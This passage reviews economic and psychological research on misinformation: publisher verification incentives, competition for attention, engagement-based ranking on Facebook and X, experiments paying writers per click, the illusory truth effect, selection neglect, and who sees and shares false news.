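Suppose there are 100 genuine publishers, readers follow 17 people each, and verification costs each publisher 13% of what it would earn from a full audience. About 80 of the 100 stories will be good. If readers expected more than that, they would share so freely that verification would not pay, and if they expected fewer, they would share more cautiously and publishers would gain by verifying.

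If ten fakes were added and nobody changed their behaviour, 80 of 110 stories would be good, or 73%. Readers who expect this become more cautious, which reduces the audience for poor stories more than for good ones, so the extra audience for a good story rises from 13 points to 18. More publishers then verify until 80% of stories are good again, or 88 of the 110. Readers end up with eight more good stories and two more poor ones than before.

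This is the most favourable case, because every publisher faces the same cost and responds strongly. If the remaining publishers found verification much more expensive, few would respond, and readers would mostly get more poor stories. Kranton and McAdams prove that a little misinformation increases the number of good stories whenever more than half of all stories are good, although the fraction of good stories still falls. A large amount reduces the number of good stories, because readers share so little that publishers are no longer rewarded for verifying.

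The result holds only if readers realise there are more fakes and become more selective. Readers who share 60% of everything out of habit would not react, so the fakes would dilute the news. McAdams's later paper, *The Economic Epidemiology of Ideas* (2026), also gives reason for caution about volume. In it, people keep the ideas that seem likely to be true, and the ideas they keep become less accurate overall as others produce more new ones. When new ideas are unlikely enough to be true, the increase makes people worse off, which gives institutions such as academic journals a reason to make publishing harder.

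### Paying for views or for actions

Some publishers earn nothing from views. An influencer may earn a commission only when followers buy a product, and a lobbyist may benefit only when readers email their representatives. The 2024 article considers only revenue from views, but an earlier draft, *Social Connectedness and the Market for Information* (Kranton and McAdams, 2022), also considers revenue from actions. In a dense network, revenue from actions has the opposite effect to revenue from views.

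Suppose, as before, that 60% of stories are good and 10% of people see each story directly. A reader who follows 1,000 people will see about 84 of them share a good story and about 36 share a poor one. Almost everybody sees both stories, so a publisher that sells views earns about the same from each. But readers can tell from the number of shares which story is good, and they act only on that one. A publisher that earns money from actions therefore has the strongest possible reason to verify its stories.

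The effect of limiting sharing may depend on how publishers earn revenue. In September 2020, Facebook limited Messenger users to forwarding a message to five people or groups at a time. Such a limit could encourage verification if publishers earn revenue from views and people are highly connected. If revenue comes from actions instead, the limit could deprive readers of evidence they use to judge stories, giving publishers less reason to verify them.

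The benefit of paying for actions depends on people judging a story independently before they share it. Readers also have to notice how many people saw the story and chose not to share it, which feeds do not normally show. So a crowd can be much less informative on a real platform than in the model. A seller who profits from a purchase also has good reason to exaggerate if buyers cannot judge the product.

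### Does competition between publishers help?

Models reach different conclusions about competition because they make different assumptions about how a new publisher affects existing ones. In the reputation model, a new publisher helps reveal existing publishers' errors. In *Competition for Attention and News Quality* (Chen and Suen, 2023), it draws away some of their readers' attention, which gives them less reason to invest in quality.

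An equation in Chen and Suen's online appendix shows how readers divide their attention among outlets. In its simplest case, where readers do not favour outlets of either political camp, a reader's reliance on each of n outlets is τ / (1 + nτ), where τ now measures how much the reader can learn from one outlet. If τ is 1, a single outlet gets a weight of 0.5, each of four outlets gets 0.2, and each of nine gets 0.1. The total weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.9, so readers learn more from the news overall while relying less on any one outlet.

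When readers pay less attention, outlets gain less from better reporting, so they lower their quality, which gives readers even less reason to pay attention. Chen and Suen describe this as a downward spiral. They also find that when attention takes less effort, more outlets survive but quality still falls. Competition may therefore leave readers better informed overall even though the average outlet gets worse. Quality here means how informative a report is, so the result does not involve readers mistaking lies for truth.

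Akerlof, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) reach a bleaker conclusion in an unpublished paper, *The attention economy*, which Capozza and colleagues summarise. Their model distinguishes content worth consuming only with sustained attention, such as a long investigation, from shallower content. When firms spend money on grabbing attention, new entrants break up the attention that deeper content needs. Shallow content can then crowd out deeper content, and readers can end up worse off as entering the market becomes cheaper. The key assumption is that half an hour of unbroken attention is worth more than the same half-hour split into thirty pieces.

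In their model of credibility, mentioned earlier, Amini and colleagues assume that media groups take attention from rivals by publishing falsehoods. When one group does so, the other has to follow to remain competitive, according to Scimex's *News sources sharing misinformation can lead to an arms race*. Suppose two groups have 50 readers each, and publishing an invented scandal takes ten readers from the rival but loses the publisher four through damaged credibility. If only one group publishes a scandal, it ends up with 56 readers and its rival with 40. If both do, each has 46. Each group does better by publishing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither did.

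In this example, the race stops if the scandal attracts only three readers, because publishing it then loses more than it gains. Open Forum's *The fake news arms race* reports that this is why Amini and colleagues recommend teaching people to judge the credibility of what they read. If readers never check, though, falsehoods do not damage a publisher's credibility, and the race would be worse than the model predicts.

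Competition for attention does not have to produce sensational news. Galperti and Trevino model readers who want to know both the facts and what other people believe, and find that competition makes news sources equally accurate and equally clear. In *Reducing misinformation on social media*, Rentschler and Samad (2026) tested competition between media firms in an experiment, and they conclude in a summary of the research that competition may reduce misinformation and improve accuracy. However, participants in economic experiments usually learn how their choices turned out, while readers of real news often do not. The reputation model suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

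### A platform that maximises sharing

Publishers compete on platforms whose algorithms decide who sees each story. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, ask what algorithm a platform would choose if it cared only about how many people shared an article. Their users weigh the evidence carefully and dislike spreading misinformation. They also enjoy having others reshare their posts and dislike having others call them out. In one of their examples, a user's payoff is

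chance the article is true − chance it is misinformation + (reshares − dislikes) / 2N

where N is the number of users on the platform. A user who does not share gets 0.

Suppose a right-wing article has a one-in-three chance of being true. Half of the users lean right and think the chance is 43% because the article fits their views. The other half lean left and think it is 20%. If everyone can see what everyone else shares, right-wing users expect as many dislikes as reshares. Their payoff from sharing is 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14, so they don't share it.

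If the algorithm shows the article only to right-wing users, nobody calls them out for sharing it, and they can expect N/2 reshares, which are worth 0.25. The payoff from sharing rises to 0.11, so they all share the article. The platform gains engagement by not showing it to the people most likely to object.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform does best to isolate like-minded users from everyone else when an article's reliability is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, it does best to connect everybody, because few people would object and a wider audience means more shares. The threshold is higher in a more polarised society or for a more divisive article, so the platform isolates users more often in those cases.

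Removing some of the misinformation can make matters worse. Readers trust the remaining articles more, as they did unlabelled headlines in the experiments on fact-check labels, so the algorithm shows those articles to more people.

| Misinformation removed | Who sees what remains | Average fraction of users a piece of misinformation reaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right-wing users | 50% |
| 20% | Right-wing users | 40% |
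| 30% | Everyone | 70% |
| 60% | Everyone | 40% |

Once the platform removes more than a quarter of the misinformation, left-wing users trust the article enough to share it if everyone else does. When the platform removes 30%, the wider audience more than offsets the removals. If a regulator sets too strict a limit on the amount of misinformation on a platform and rarely detects violations, the platform may do better to ignore the limit and risk a fine.

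A platform's incentive to isolate like-minded users depends on people caring what others think of their posts. Users who never consider whether an article is false, or whether anyone will object, would share it in a mixed feed too. The platform would then have little reason to separate people, and misinformation could reach everyone, spread by carelessness about accuracy instead of by filter bubbles.

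Evidence from Meta supports only part of this account. Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment during the 2020 American election in which Guess, Malhotra and others randomly gave some of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms, as expected if the algorithm promoted engagement. On Facebook they also saw more ideologically mixed content, which fits the model's prediction that the algorithm narrows the range of views people see. But they saw more content from untrustworthy sources too, perhaps because Meta's usual algorithm was deliberately demoting such sources. Acemoglu and colleagues say that their assumption of a platform indifferent to truth best describes the period before the public backlash against misinformation, when companies had less reason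 to give up engagement for accuracy.

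## What do publishers produce when they are paid for clicks?

In the models of verification, a publisher either checks a story or doesn't. A publisher paid for clicks has other options, most of them less daring than inventing news. Suppose a town council raises parking charges by 5%. "Fury as council hits drivers again" is sensational because it uses emotion to attract readers, though some drivers may be furious. "You'll never guess what the council did to drivers" is uninformative because anyone who doesn't click learns nothing. "Council to ban cars" is false. Critics of clickbait often treat these as one problem. Experiments on click incentives provide good evidence about sensational and uninformative news, but much less about false news.

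### Emotional headlines

The website Upworthy used to test several headlines for each story by showing them to visitors at random. Digital Content Next's *Do negative headlines drive news traffic* (2023) describes an analysis by Robertson and others of 22,743 of these tests from 2013 to 2015. Each additional negative word raised the click-through rate, the proportion of people shown a headline who click on it, by 2.3%. Visitors clicked on about 1.5% of showings (5.7 million of 370 million), so an extra negative word would bring about 35 more clicks per 100,000 showings. Ten million showings would yield only 3,500 extra clicks, worth about $18 if advertisers pay $5 per thousand views. But changing a word costs nothing, and a site can do it to every story.

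Negativity may not attract every audience. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* reports experiments in which people who wanted credible information took negative language as a sign of manipulation and engaged less, while the same language could appeal to people reading for enjoyment.

English-language headlines have grown longer and more negative over the past two decades, at good and bad outlets alike, according to the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed about 40 million of them. The researchers mention online competition as a possible cause, along with cheaper production and a general change in style.

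Berger (2024), in *How digital media markets amplify news sentiment*, described an experiment to isolate the effect of money. The plan was to recruit 400 journalists in Germany and randomly assign them to a flat payment, one that rose with clicks on their headlines, or one that rose with newsletter sign-ups. The journalists wrote headlines for articles they were given, and also picked headlines from menus with a positive, a neutral and a negative version. Those paid for clicks or sign-ups chose more emotional headlines, according to a seminar summary of the same title from ZEW, a German economic research institute.

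In Berger's study, paying journalists for sign-ups did not encourage restraint, although subscriptions are supposed to reward quality. Readers decided whether to sign up after seeing a headline, so the journalists competed to make a good first impression. A newspaper that needs subscribers to renew has more reason to care what they think after reading.

Berger also showed the headlines to a separate sample of German readers and measured how long they read and how much they knew about the topics. Capozza and colleagues report that the attention-grabbing headlines attracted more attention, but readers learned less.

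### Paying writers by the view

In *Incentivizing Engagement*, Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) tested paying writers by the click for five months at a Kenyan news site funded by advertising. The site bought articles from freelancers across the country for 100 shillings each, a little under a dollar. Of 217 writers, 72 stayed on this flat rate, 74 moved to pay-per-click and 71 chose between the two.

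Under pay-per-click, an article with fewer than 400 views earned nothing. An article with 400 to 800 views earned 0.125 shillings per view, and each view beyond 800 added 0.012 shillings. An article with 800 views earned the usual 100 shillings, and one with 5,000 views earned about 150.

| Average per writer | Flat rate | Pay-per-click |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published in 100 days | 62 | 16 |
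| Views per article | 1,320 | 5,245 |
| Views per day | 724 | 1,495 |
| Pay per day, in shillings | 62 | 32 |
| Articles about politics | 35% | 68% |
| Articles about national rather than local news | 38% | 57% |

The pay-per-click column is the flat-rate average plus the estimated effect of the contract. Each row is a separate estimate, so the rows do not multiply exactly.

The change benefited the site, which cut its payments to writers from about 85 shillings per 1,000 views to about 21. The writers spent 25% more time on each day's submissions but earned half as much overall, because they published so much less. Uncertainty about pay probably explains much of the drop in output. Based on the site's past figures, 27% of articles would have earned nothing under the new contract, and the writers who described themselves as averse to risk cut back most.

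Under pay-per-click, writers published fewer articles and devoted a smaller share of them to local events. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 38 local stories per writer in 100 days at the flat rate and 7 under pay-per-click. Political stories fell from about 22 to 11 but made up a larger share of the total. The site covered a narrower range of subjects, and readers viewed each story far more often.

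The articles also became more negative. Their tone, measured by counting positive and negative words, was 58% more negative, and headlines contained 17% fewer positive words but no more negative ones. Software that scores text for toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language, rated pay-per-click articles 83% higher, though the score rose only from about 0.004 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the move into politics. It began in September 2017, the day after Kenya's Supreme Court annulled a presidential election, when political stories had an unusually large audience. Editors also often rejected articles that duplicated published ones, so writers on the flat rate may have left politics to faster colleagues. If every writer had been on pay-per-click, no flat-rate writers would have been left to cover other topics, but there would also have been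 more competition for each political story.

Editors who did not know how each writer was paid rated the articles from 1 to 5 for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style. The average rating was 2.7, and paying writers by the click had no detectable effect on it. Because a single score covered all four qualities, livelier writing could have offset some loss of accuracy. But nothing in the ratings suggests that writers had started making things up.

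### Leaving out the details

In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) looked more closely at accuracy by hiring 149 freelance writers to summarize published research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. They produced 595 summaries, each with a headline and about three sentences. All the writers received the same materials, including the press release, but some earned a $5 bonus if a reader could answer questions about the research, others if a reader chose to read more, and others if a reader thought their summary would be shared most.

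Independent coders then split each summary into pieces of information and compared them with the materials. Writers whose bonus depended on informing readers included 4.3 accurate pieces on average. Those who wanted clicks included about 0.6 fewer, and those who wanted shares 0.8 fewer. Both groups filled the space with their own material, often about why the research mattered to the reader. They were less likely to mention whom or what the researchers had studied, and about five times as likely to use an exclamation mark.

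Pieces of information that contradicted the materials or left out something important were rare in every group, at 0.35 to 0.39 per summary. This is the best evidence that chasing attention need not produce falsehoods, but it could miss false additions, because coders classed anything the writers added as new, whether it was true or false. Writers who wanted shares more often drew conclusions that the research did not support, in about 41% of summaries compared with 29%, although that difference could be due to chance.

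A separate group of Americans read the summaries and answered questions about the research with the text in front of them. They got 57% right with the informative summaries and 5.5 percentage points fewer with the ones written for clicks. But the summaries written for clicks got more clicks, 25% compared with 20%. People who clicked then read a page or two of detail and got over 80% right.

Whether readers as a whole end up knowing more depends on how many click. With the informative summaries, average knowledge is

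0.20 × 82% + 0.80 × 57% = 62%.

With the summaries written for clicks, it is about

0.25 × 82% + 0.75 × 51.5% = 59%.

The click rate would have had to reach 34% to make up the difference. At Facebook's average click rate of about 6%, most people would get only the poorer summary. The loss shrank when readers had to answer from memory, partly because they soon forgot the details in the informative summaries.

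Readers who didn't click could also get the wrong idea from accurate statements. After reading summaries written for clicks, people were more likely to think that doctors officially recommended what the research had only begun to suggest, such as eating certain vegetables to prevent cancer. But Serra-Garcia says in UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform* that this is "not a simple story that clickbait is bad".

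None of these experiments gave writers much reason to lie. Berger's journalists started from finished articles, Serra-Garcia's freelancers had a press release and knew that a researcher had hired them, and the Kenyan writers had to get past an editor. The experiments show what happens when people with accurate material chase clicks. Somebody who sets up a website to invent stories starts without accurate material and would save money by not looking for it. The pull towards implausible stories also doesn't seem universal, since believable headlines did slightly better on the mainstream sites in the Facebook data discussed earlier.

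Publishers can also respond to online competition by publishing more serious news. Capozza and colleagues describe research by Bhuller and others on Norwegian newspapers, which lost much of their revenue as broadband spread. Local papers cut costs, but they also printed less tabloid material and more serious news that other sites were unlikely to duplicate.

### Do readers want what they click on?

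A publisher that supplies angry political stories may simply be serving customers who click on them. *What do news readers want* (Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer, 2026) presents evidence against an influential view among scholars of mass communication that most people never much wanted political news and absorbed it only because newspapers and broadcasters bundled it with more popular material. Capozza and colleagues used near-random variation in when readers hit a paywall, the point at which a site asks them to subscribe before reading on. If readers who meet the paywall at an investigation subscribe more often than similar readers who meet it at a celebrity story, the difference indicates what the investigation is worth to them.

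Readers were very willing to pay for news about subjects such as local politics and public health. Clicks and reading time severely understated the demand for investigative journalism. Suppose a celebrity story gets 100,000 views and brings in 10 subscribers, while an investigation gets 20,000 views and brings in 20. If advertisers pay $5 per thousand views and each subscriber is worth $100, the celebrity story earns $1,500 and the investigation earns $2,100, before the cost of reporting. An editor who looks only at views will think the celebrity story is five times as valuable.

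This evidence comes from people spending their own money, so it does not depend on what they tell a researcher. But only one American in five pays for online news, and those who do may care about it more than everyone else. Some may also subscribe as a donation, to support investigations they don't intend to read.

People can follow sources that differ from what they want because of inertia or misjudgment. In the Facebook experiment by Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, users also followed pages that were more extreme than the ones they said they wanted, partly because people rarely review pages they chose years ago and partly because they misjudged which sources were reliable. When the researchers asked people to choose their pages afresh, the news they saw became less slanted, and the change lasted. If they had preferred extreme news, they would have chosen the same pages again.

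Capozza and colleagues also describe a study by Epstein and others of the feeds of 715 American users of X. The researchers labelled posts by the basic human values expressed in them and compared these with the values the users said they held. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow matched their stated values, but X's engagement-based ranking tended to amplify values they cared about less. This suggests that engagement is an unreliable guide to what people want. The study did not measure whether posts were true, so it does not show that ranking promotes falsehoods against people's wishes.

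Readers also ask for calmer news when they can. Chopra and others built an app that let people use AI to change how a story was presented. By far the most popular option removed opinion, and almost nobody asked for a more negative version. Users were more satisfied but did not read more, so a publisher that sells advertising would have gained nothing from offering it.

### Why clicks still count as evidence

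Clicks have one advantage over surveys in that people make them when nobody is asking. People who tell a researcher they want balanced, factual reporting may be describing who they would like to be. Capozza and colleagues cite an experiment by Bursztyn and others in which American television viewers across the political spectrum chose opinion programmes over straight news, even when the researchers offered meaningful rewards for learning facts. In a 48-country survey, most people said they preferred reading news to watching it, yet 77% had watched online news video in the previous week. Platforms may be pushing video on people who don't want it, or people may like it more than they admit.

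Removing a personalised feed can also leave people worse served. In a study of 8 million social media users in India, Kalra replaced the ranking algorithm with a random selection of posts. Use of the platform fell by 35%. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mainly because people with a strong interest in them, who had apparently been getting what they wanted, spent less time there.

But a person can want something in the moment and still prefer to have less of it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. Some of their participants accepted binding limits on their screen time and were willing to pay to keep them. A publisher that maximises clicks from such people will supply more than they want. Click-through rates also leave out readers who have stopped visiting. About four in ten people in the same 48-country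 survey said they often or sometimes avoid the news, and many blamed its negativity and repetition.

### What ranking adds

A platform's ranking determines how many people see a headline and can click on it. Simonov and others estimated that a day in the top five stories on Yandex News, Russia's largest news aggregator, brought an outlet nearly 380,000 extra visitors. Such rewards affect what outlets write. After a law made aggregators less likely to feature independent outlets, those outlets began writing longer articles with longer titles, which suited the algorithm less.

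Whether ranking favours unreliable news depends on what the platform puts into the ranking. In the Meta experiment described earlier, people saw more untrustworthy sources without the algorithm. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts from people's feeds sharply reduced the untrustworthy material they saw. On X, Gauthier and others paid people to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and found that the algorithm demoted mainstream media and led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following those accounts after they switched the algorithm off, so an algorithm can still affect what people see after they stop using it.

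Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, tried to find the part of X's system responsible for spreading unreliable news. X published much of its code in 2023. For each candidate post, a model predicts how likely the user is to reply, repost, like and so on, and the system adds these chances up with fixed weights:

score = 13.5 × chance of a reply + 1 × chance of a repost + 0.5 × chance of a like + other terms

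Li and Gao argue that the formula goes wrong by adding expected likes, reposts and replies together, so that enough likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. Liking or reposting takes one click and often no reading, while a reply takes some thought. Adding them together helps posts that link to unreliable sites, because those posts attract proportionally fewer replies. Among 2024 election posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement for unreliable sources and 46% for reliable ones.

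Suppose a post from an unreliable site has a 1% chance of getting a reply, a 6% chance of a repost and a 20% chance of a like, while for a post from a reliable site the chances are 1.8%, 1% and 6%.

| Rule | Unreliable site | Reliable site |
|---|---|---|
| Replies weighted 13.5 | 0.295 | 0.283 |
| Replies weighted 5 | 0.210 | 0.130 |
| Replies weighted 13.5, with a lower score for posts unlikely to get replies | 0.197 | 0.283 |

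The unreliable post scores slightly higher under the 2023 formula, and much higher with a weight of 5, the figure X published in August 2026. The rule in the last row proportionally cuts the score of any post with less than a 1.5% chance of a reply, so the unreliable post keeps only two-thirds of its score. Li and Gao call this kind of rule a gate. In their simulation of X, changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of unreliable sources and sometimes increased it, whereas a gate reduced it significantly without lowering total engagement.

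The researchers rebuilt the system and fitted it to past posts, so nobody has yet tried the gate on real users. They also judged each post by the site it linked to, which meant a true story on a bad site counted as misinformation. The weakest assumption is probably that replies show thought. Many replies are insults, and a false story can draw plenty of replies from people pointing out that it is false. Publishers could also adapt to a gate by ending every post with a question.

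Ranking cannot fully explain why low-quality links do better, because Mosleh and colleagues found that they also do so on Mastodon, where the feed is chronological.

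## Does engaging without checking change what people believe?

Sharing a false story is weak evidence of believing it. In Study 6 by Pennycook and colleagues, described earlier, belief explained only about a third of the intended shares of false headlines.

Share counts also miss people who see a claim without sharing it, and merely seeing it may make it more believable to them.

### Familiar claims seem truer

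People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants see a list of statements, often trivia they are unlikely to know, and do a task that doesn't involve judging truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. Researchers measure the effect as the difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements.

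The usual explanation is that people take in a familiar claim more easily and mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Ease is sometimes a fair guide, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that it can also come from having read the same words before.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by g = 0.37, or 0.37 times the typical spread of ratings. If ratings follow bell curves, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. For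 news headlines, the difference was only 0.17, or about 55% of the time, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.34. Repetition raised ratings of true and false statements about equally.

The effect also occurs outside Western countries. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, people in India rated false COVID-19 headlines 4.4% more accurate if they had seen them before, and people in the Philippines rated them 7.0% more accurate. Content moderators, who review posts for a living, were also susceptible.

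Inattention makes the effect of prior exposure stronger. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Calvillo and Smelter (2020) asked 403 Americans to rate 16 political headlines, half of them false. One group rated how interesting the headlines were and the other how truthful. After answering questions about themselves and taking a short reasoning test, everyone rated the accuracy of those headlines and 16 new ones from 1 to 4.

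| First rated the headlines for | False, new | False, repeated | True, new | True, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 2.07 | 2.28 | 2.75 | 2.90 |
| Truthfulness | 2.17 | 2.18 | 2.72 | 2.79 |

One repetition raised belief in false headlines by 0.21 points among people who had first considered how interesting the headlines were, compared with 0.01 among people who had first considered whether they were true. The 0.21-point increase is nearly a third of the gap in belief between new false headlines and new true ones. Across all headlines, the effect of repetition was d = 0.38 in the interest group and 0.13 in the truthfulness group. In a smaller experiment with 172 people, the pattern was similar (0.33 against 0.10), though the difference between those groups could be due to chance.

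Repetition also increased belief in true headlines, so the interest group could still tell true from false almost as well after seeing headlines twice. The gap between true and false headlines shrank only from 0.68 to 0.62. Repetition does more harm when a reader sees a falsehood more often than the truth, as when a partisan feed repeats an invented scandal every day for a week.

Across the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the illusory-truth effect was 0.10 when people judged whether a claim was true when they first saw it, 0.42 when they did something unrelated and 0.47 when they just read or listened. One possible reason, described in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, is that people who judge a statement store a "true" or "false" tag with it in memory. The protection seems to wear off after about two days, perhaps because people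 forget the tag while the claim still feels familiar. Doubts about sensational headlines can fade similarly. Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, describes research in which readers at first distrusted headlines that began with words such as "Shocking" but later came to believe the claims.

Thinking about accuracy also helps only people who know enough to judge. Calvillo and Smelter cite experiments by Brashier and others in which first rating whether claims were true removed the effect only when participants already knew the facts. Someone reading a story that broke an hour ago can think hard about whether it is true and still be unable to tell.

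### What the reader never sees

A reader can judge every story correctly and still form a false picture of the world, because publishers and feeds choose which stories to show. News covers terrorist attacks but not the days without them, and feeds also favour stories that suit the reader.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people allow for such filtering. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the other numbers on their chosen side of 100, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three, and hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

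In one round, participants saw the numbers 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The computer had held back two more numbers, which had to be below 100. Numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. A control group that saw a 70 in place of each missing number answered 109.8 on average. The others averaged 119.4, almost halfway between the best estimate and the average of the four numbers they saw.

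Over all eight rounds, the filtering moved people's answers 40–60% of the way from the correct estimate to the naive one. Few people made a partial correction, and about 60% of participants usually either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them. Feedback on earlier rounds did not help, but an on-screen reminder of the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half. Economists call this mistake selection neglect. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence of it from an investment game where people learned from other people's results.

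Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show them. Newsreaders do not know how a feed chooses stories, so they may correct for the selection even less, although they also learn about the world from their own lives. Checking each story would not solve the problem, because every number Enke's participants saw was genuine.

### Losing the caveats

When people retell news, they tend to pass on the claim but lose the reasons to doubt it. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some heard a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. They could earn a bonus if listeners reacted to the message as they would to the original. The forecast predicted either a rise or a fall, and the speaker sounded either well informed or unsure. Other participants heard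 either the original or a retelling.

Among people who heard a retelling, the gap between what listeners thought high and low forecasts predicted was 34% smaller than among people who heard the originals. The gap in perceived reliability between reliable and unreliable forecasts was 91% smaller. For example, if people who hear the originals rate a solid forecast 90 out of 100 for reliability and a shaky one 30, the retelling would move those ratings to about 63 and 57, assuming the shaky forecast gains as much credibility as the solid one loses. Listeners to the originals changed their expectations twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while listeners to the retellings changed theirs by about the same amount after both.

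When asked, the people retelling the forecasts remembered how reliable the forecasts were. They considered this as important to pass on as the forecast itself, but only about a third mentioned it. When the recording screen reminded them to cover both, information about reliability was no longer lost more than the forecast. *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports a somewhat smaller difference than the earlier version, with reliability lost more than twice as much as the claim.

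This is similar to inattention to accuracy, because the speaker knows how good the evidence is and would like to say so, but does not think of it at the time. Sharing a post passes it on unchanged, so the result applies more to the comments people add and the conversations that follow than to plain shares.

### Stopping at the headline

A headline is also a retelling, and its writer may earn money from clicks. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* reports an experiment on 629 American adults, using a story about research that found a modest link between white wine and skin cancer. Participants saw a headline that was accurate, one phrased as a question, or the original exaggerated one, which called the link "scary". Half saw only the headline, and half also read an article that described the findings correctly.

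Participants then answered three questions about facts in the article. Reading the article raised the average score by 0.73 with the accurate headline and 0.67 with the question headline, but made almost no difference (0.01) with the exaggerated one. The effect on comprehension is less clear. When asked to apply what they had learned, participants who had read the article did better whatever the headline. The headlines also did not change how much participants thought wine endangered them personally.

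Headlines can mislead without exaggerating. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* reports that headlines stressing a minor point of an article changed what readers remembered, inferred and intended to do. Pictures can mislead too. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) distinguishes previews that a better headline would fix from those whose picture suggests the wrong event or person so strongly that rewording would not help.

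### Small effects on many people

Each of these effects is modest, and most of the experiments measured them within minutes. Their importance depends on how many people they reach. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) worked this out for COVID-19 vaccines with a simple rule:

total effect = number of people who see a story × average change in each of them.

For example, suppose an invented story lowers the proportion of its readers who intend to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, and an accurate but alarming story lowers it by 0.3 points. If a million people read the invented story, 15,000 fewer of them will intend to get vaccinated. If 50 million read the accurate one, 150,000 fewer will, which is ten times the effect even though the accurate story is a fifth as persuasive.

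To estimate how persuasive stories were, the researchers showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health. The researchers used this finding to estimate the effects of 13,206 links widely viewed on Facebook in early 2021, then multiplied each estimate by the link's audience. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), these links received 2.7 billion views, and 0.3% of those views went to links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation.

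CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. Flagged stories were more persuasive per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, or one for every 27 users.

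The most-viewed story, from the Chicago Tribune, reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after being vaccinated and that officials were investigating why. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never read that. The headline also did not mention the many vaccinated doctors who were well.

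An exploratory calculation suggests that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the unflagged sceptical stories. This number is much less certain than the finding that audience size matters. Survey participants looked at headlines because someone asked them to, whereas people scrolling through Facebook may barely notice them. The calculation also adds up thousands of links as if a person's tenth alarming story had as much effect as the first. If later stories matter less, the total for unflagged stories is too high, and so is the factor of 46, because few people saw even one flagged story.

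The comparison also does not show that false stories would be harmless without moderation, since Facebook's efforts against them may be one reason so few people saw them. The data cover only links, not videos, photographs or text that people posted directly, according to VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation*.

### Who sees and shares false news

The few views that false news gets are also concentrated among a small number of people. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, followed about 16,000 American voters on Twitter. They found that 1% of these voters accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources, and 0.1% accounted for nearly 80% of the shares.

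Sharing was similarly concentrated four years later. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, found that 2,107 people in a panel of 664,391 voters shared 80% of the fake news. The researchers found no sign that these supersharers automated their posts, and concluded that they retweeted persistently by hand. The supersharers' posts could reach about 5% of the registered voters on Twitter.

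Exposure to false stories is concentrated among a small group of heavy users, which limits how much belief repetition can create. Most people see too few false stories to see any one of them often. The heaviest users see them constantly, but many probably sought them out because they already believed something similar. Mainstream headlines, by contrast, can reach the same large audience repeatedly.

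### How much does false news matter?

Some researchers conclude from figures like these that false news matters little. Others think public alarm has outrun the evidence. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, counted 118 academic papers that mentioned misinformation in 2011 and 3,380 in 2023. They compare the alarm with the Satanic panic of the 1980s, an unfounded American scare about cults abusing children. Earlier research on misinformation and memory played a public role in that panic too. The history is a useful warning, but people can panic about a real problem, and the exposure figures are better evidence than a count of papers, which does not measure how a headline affects a reader.

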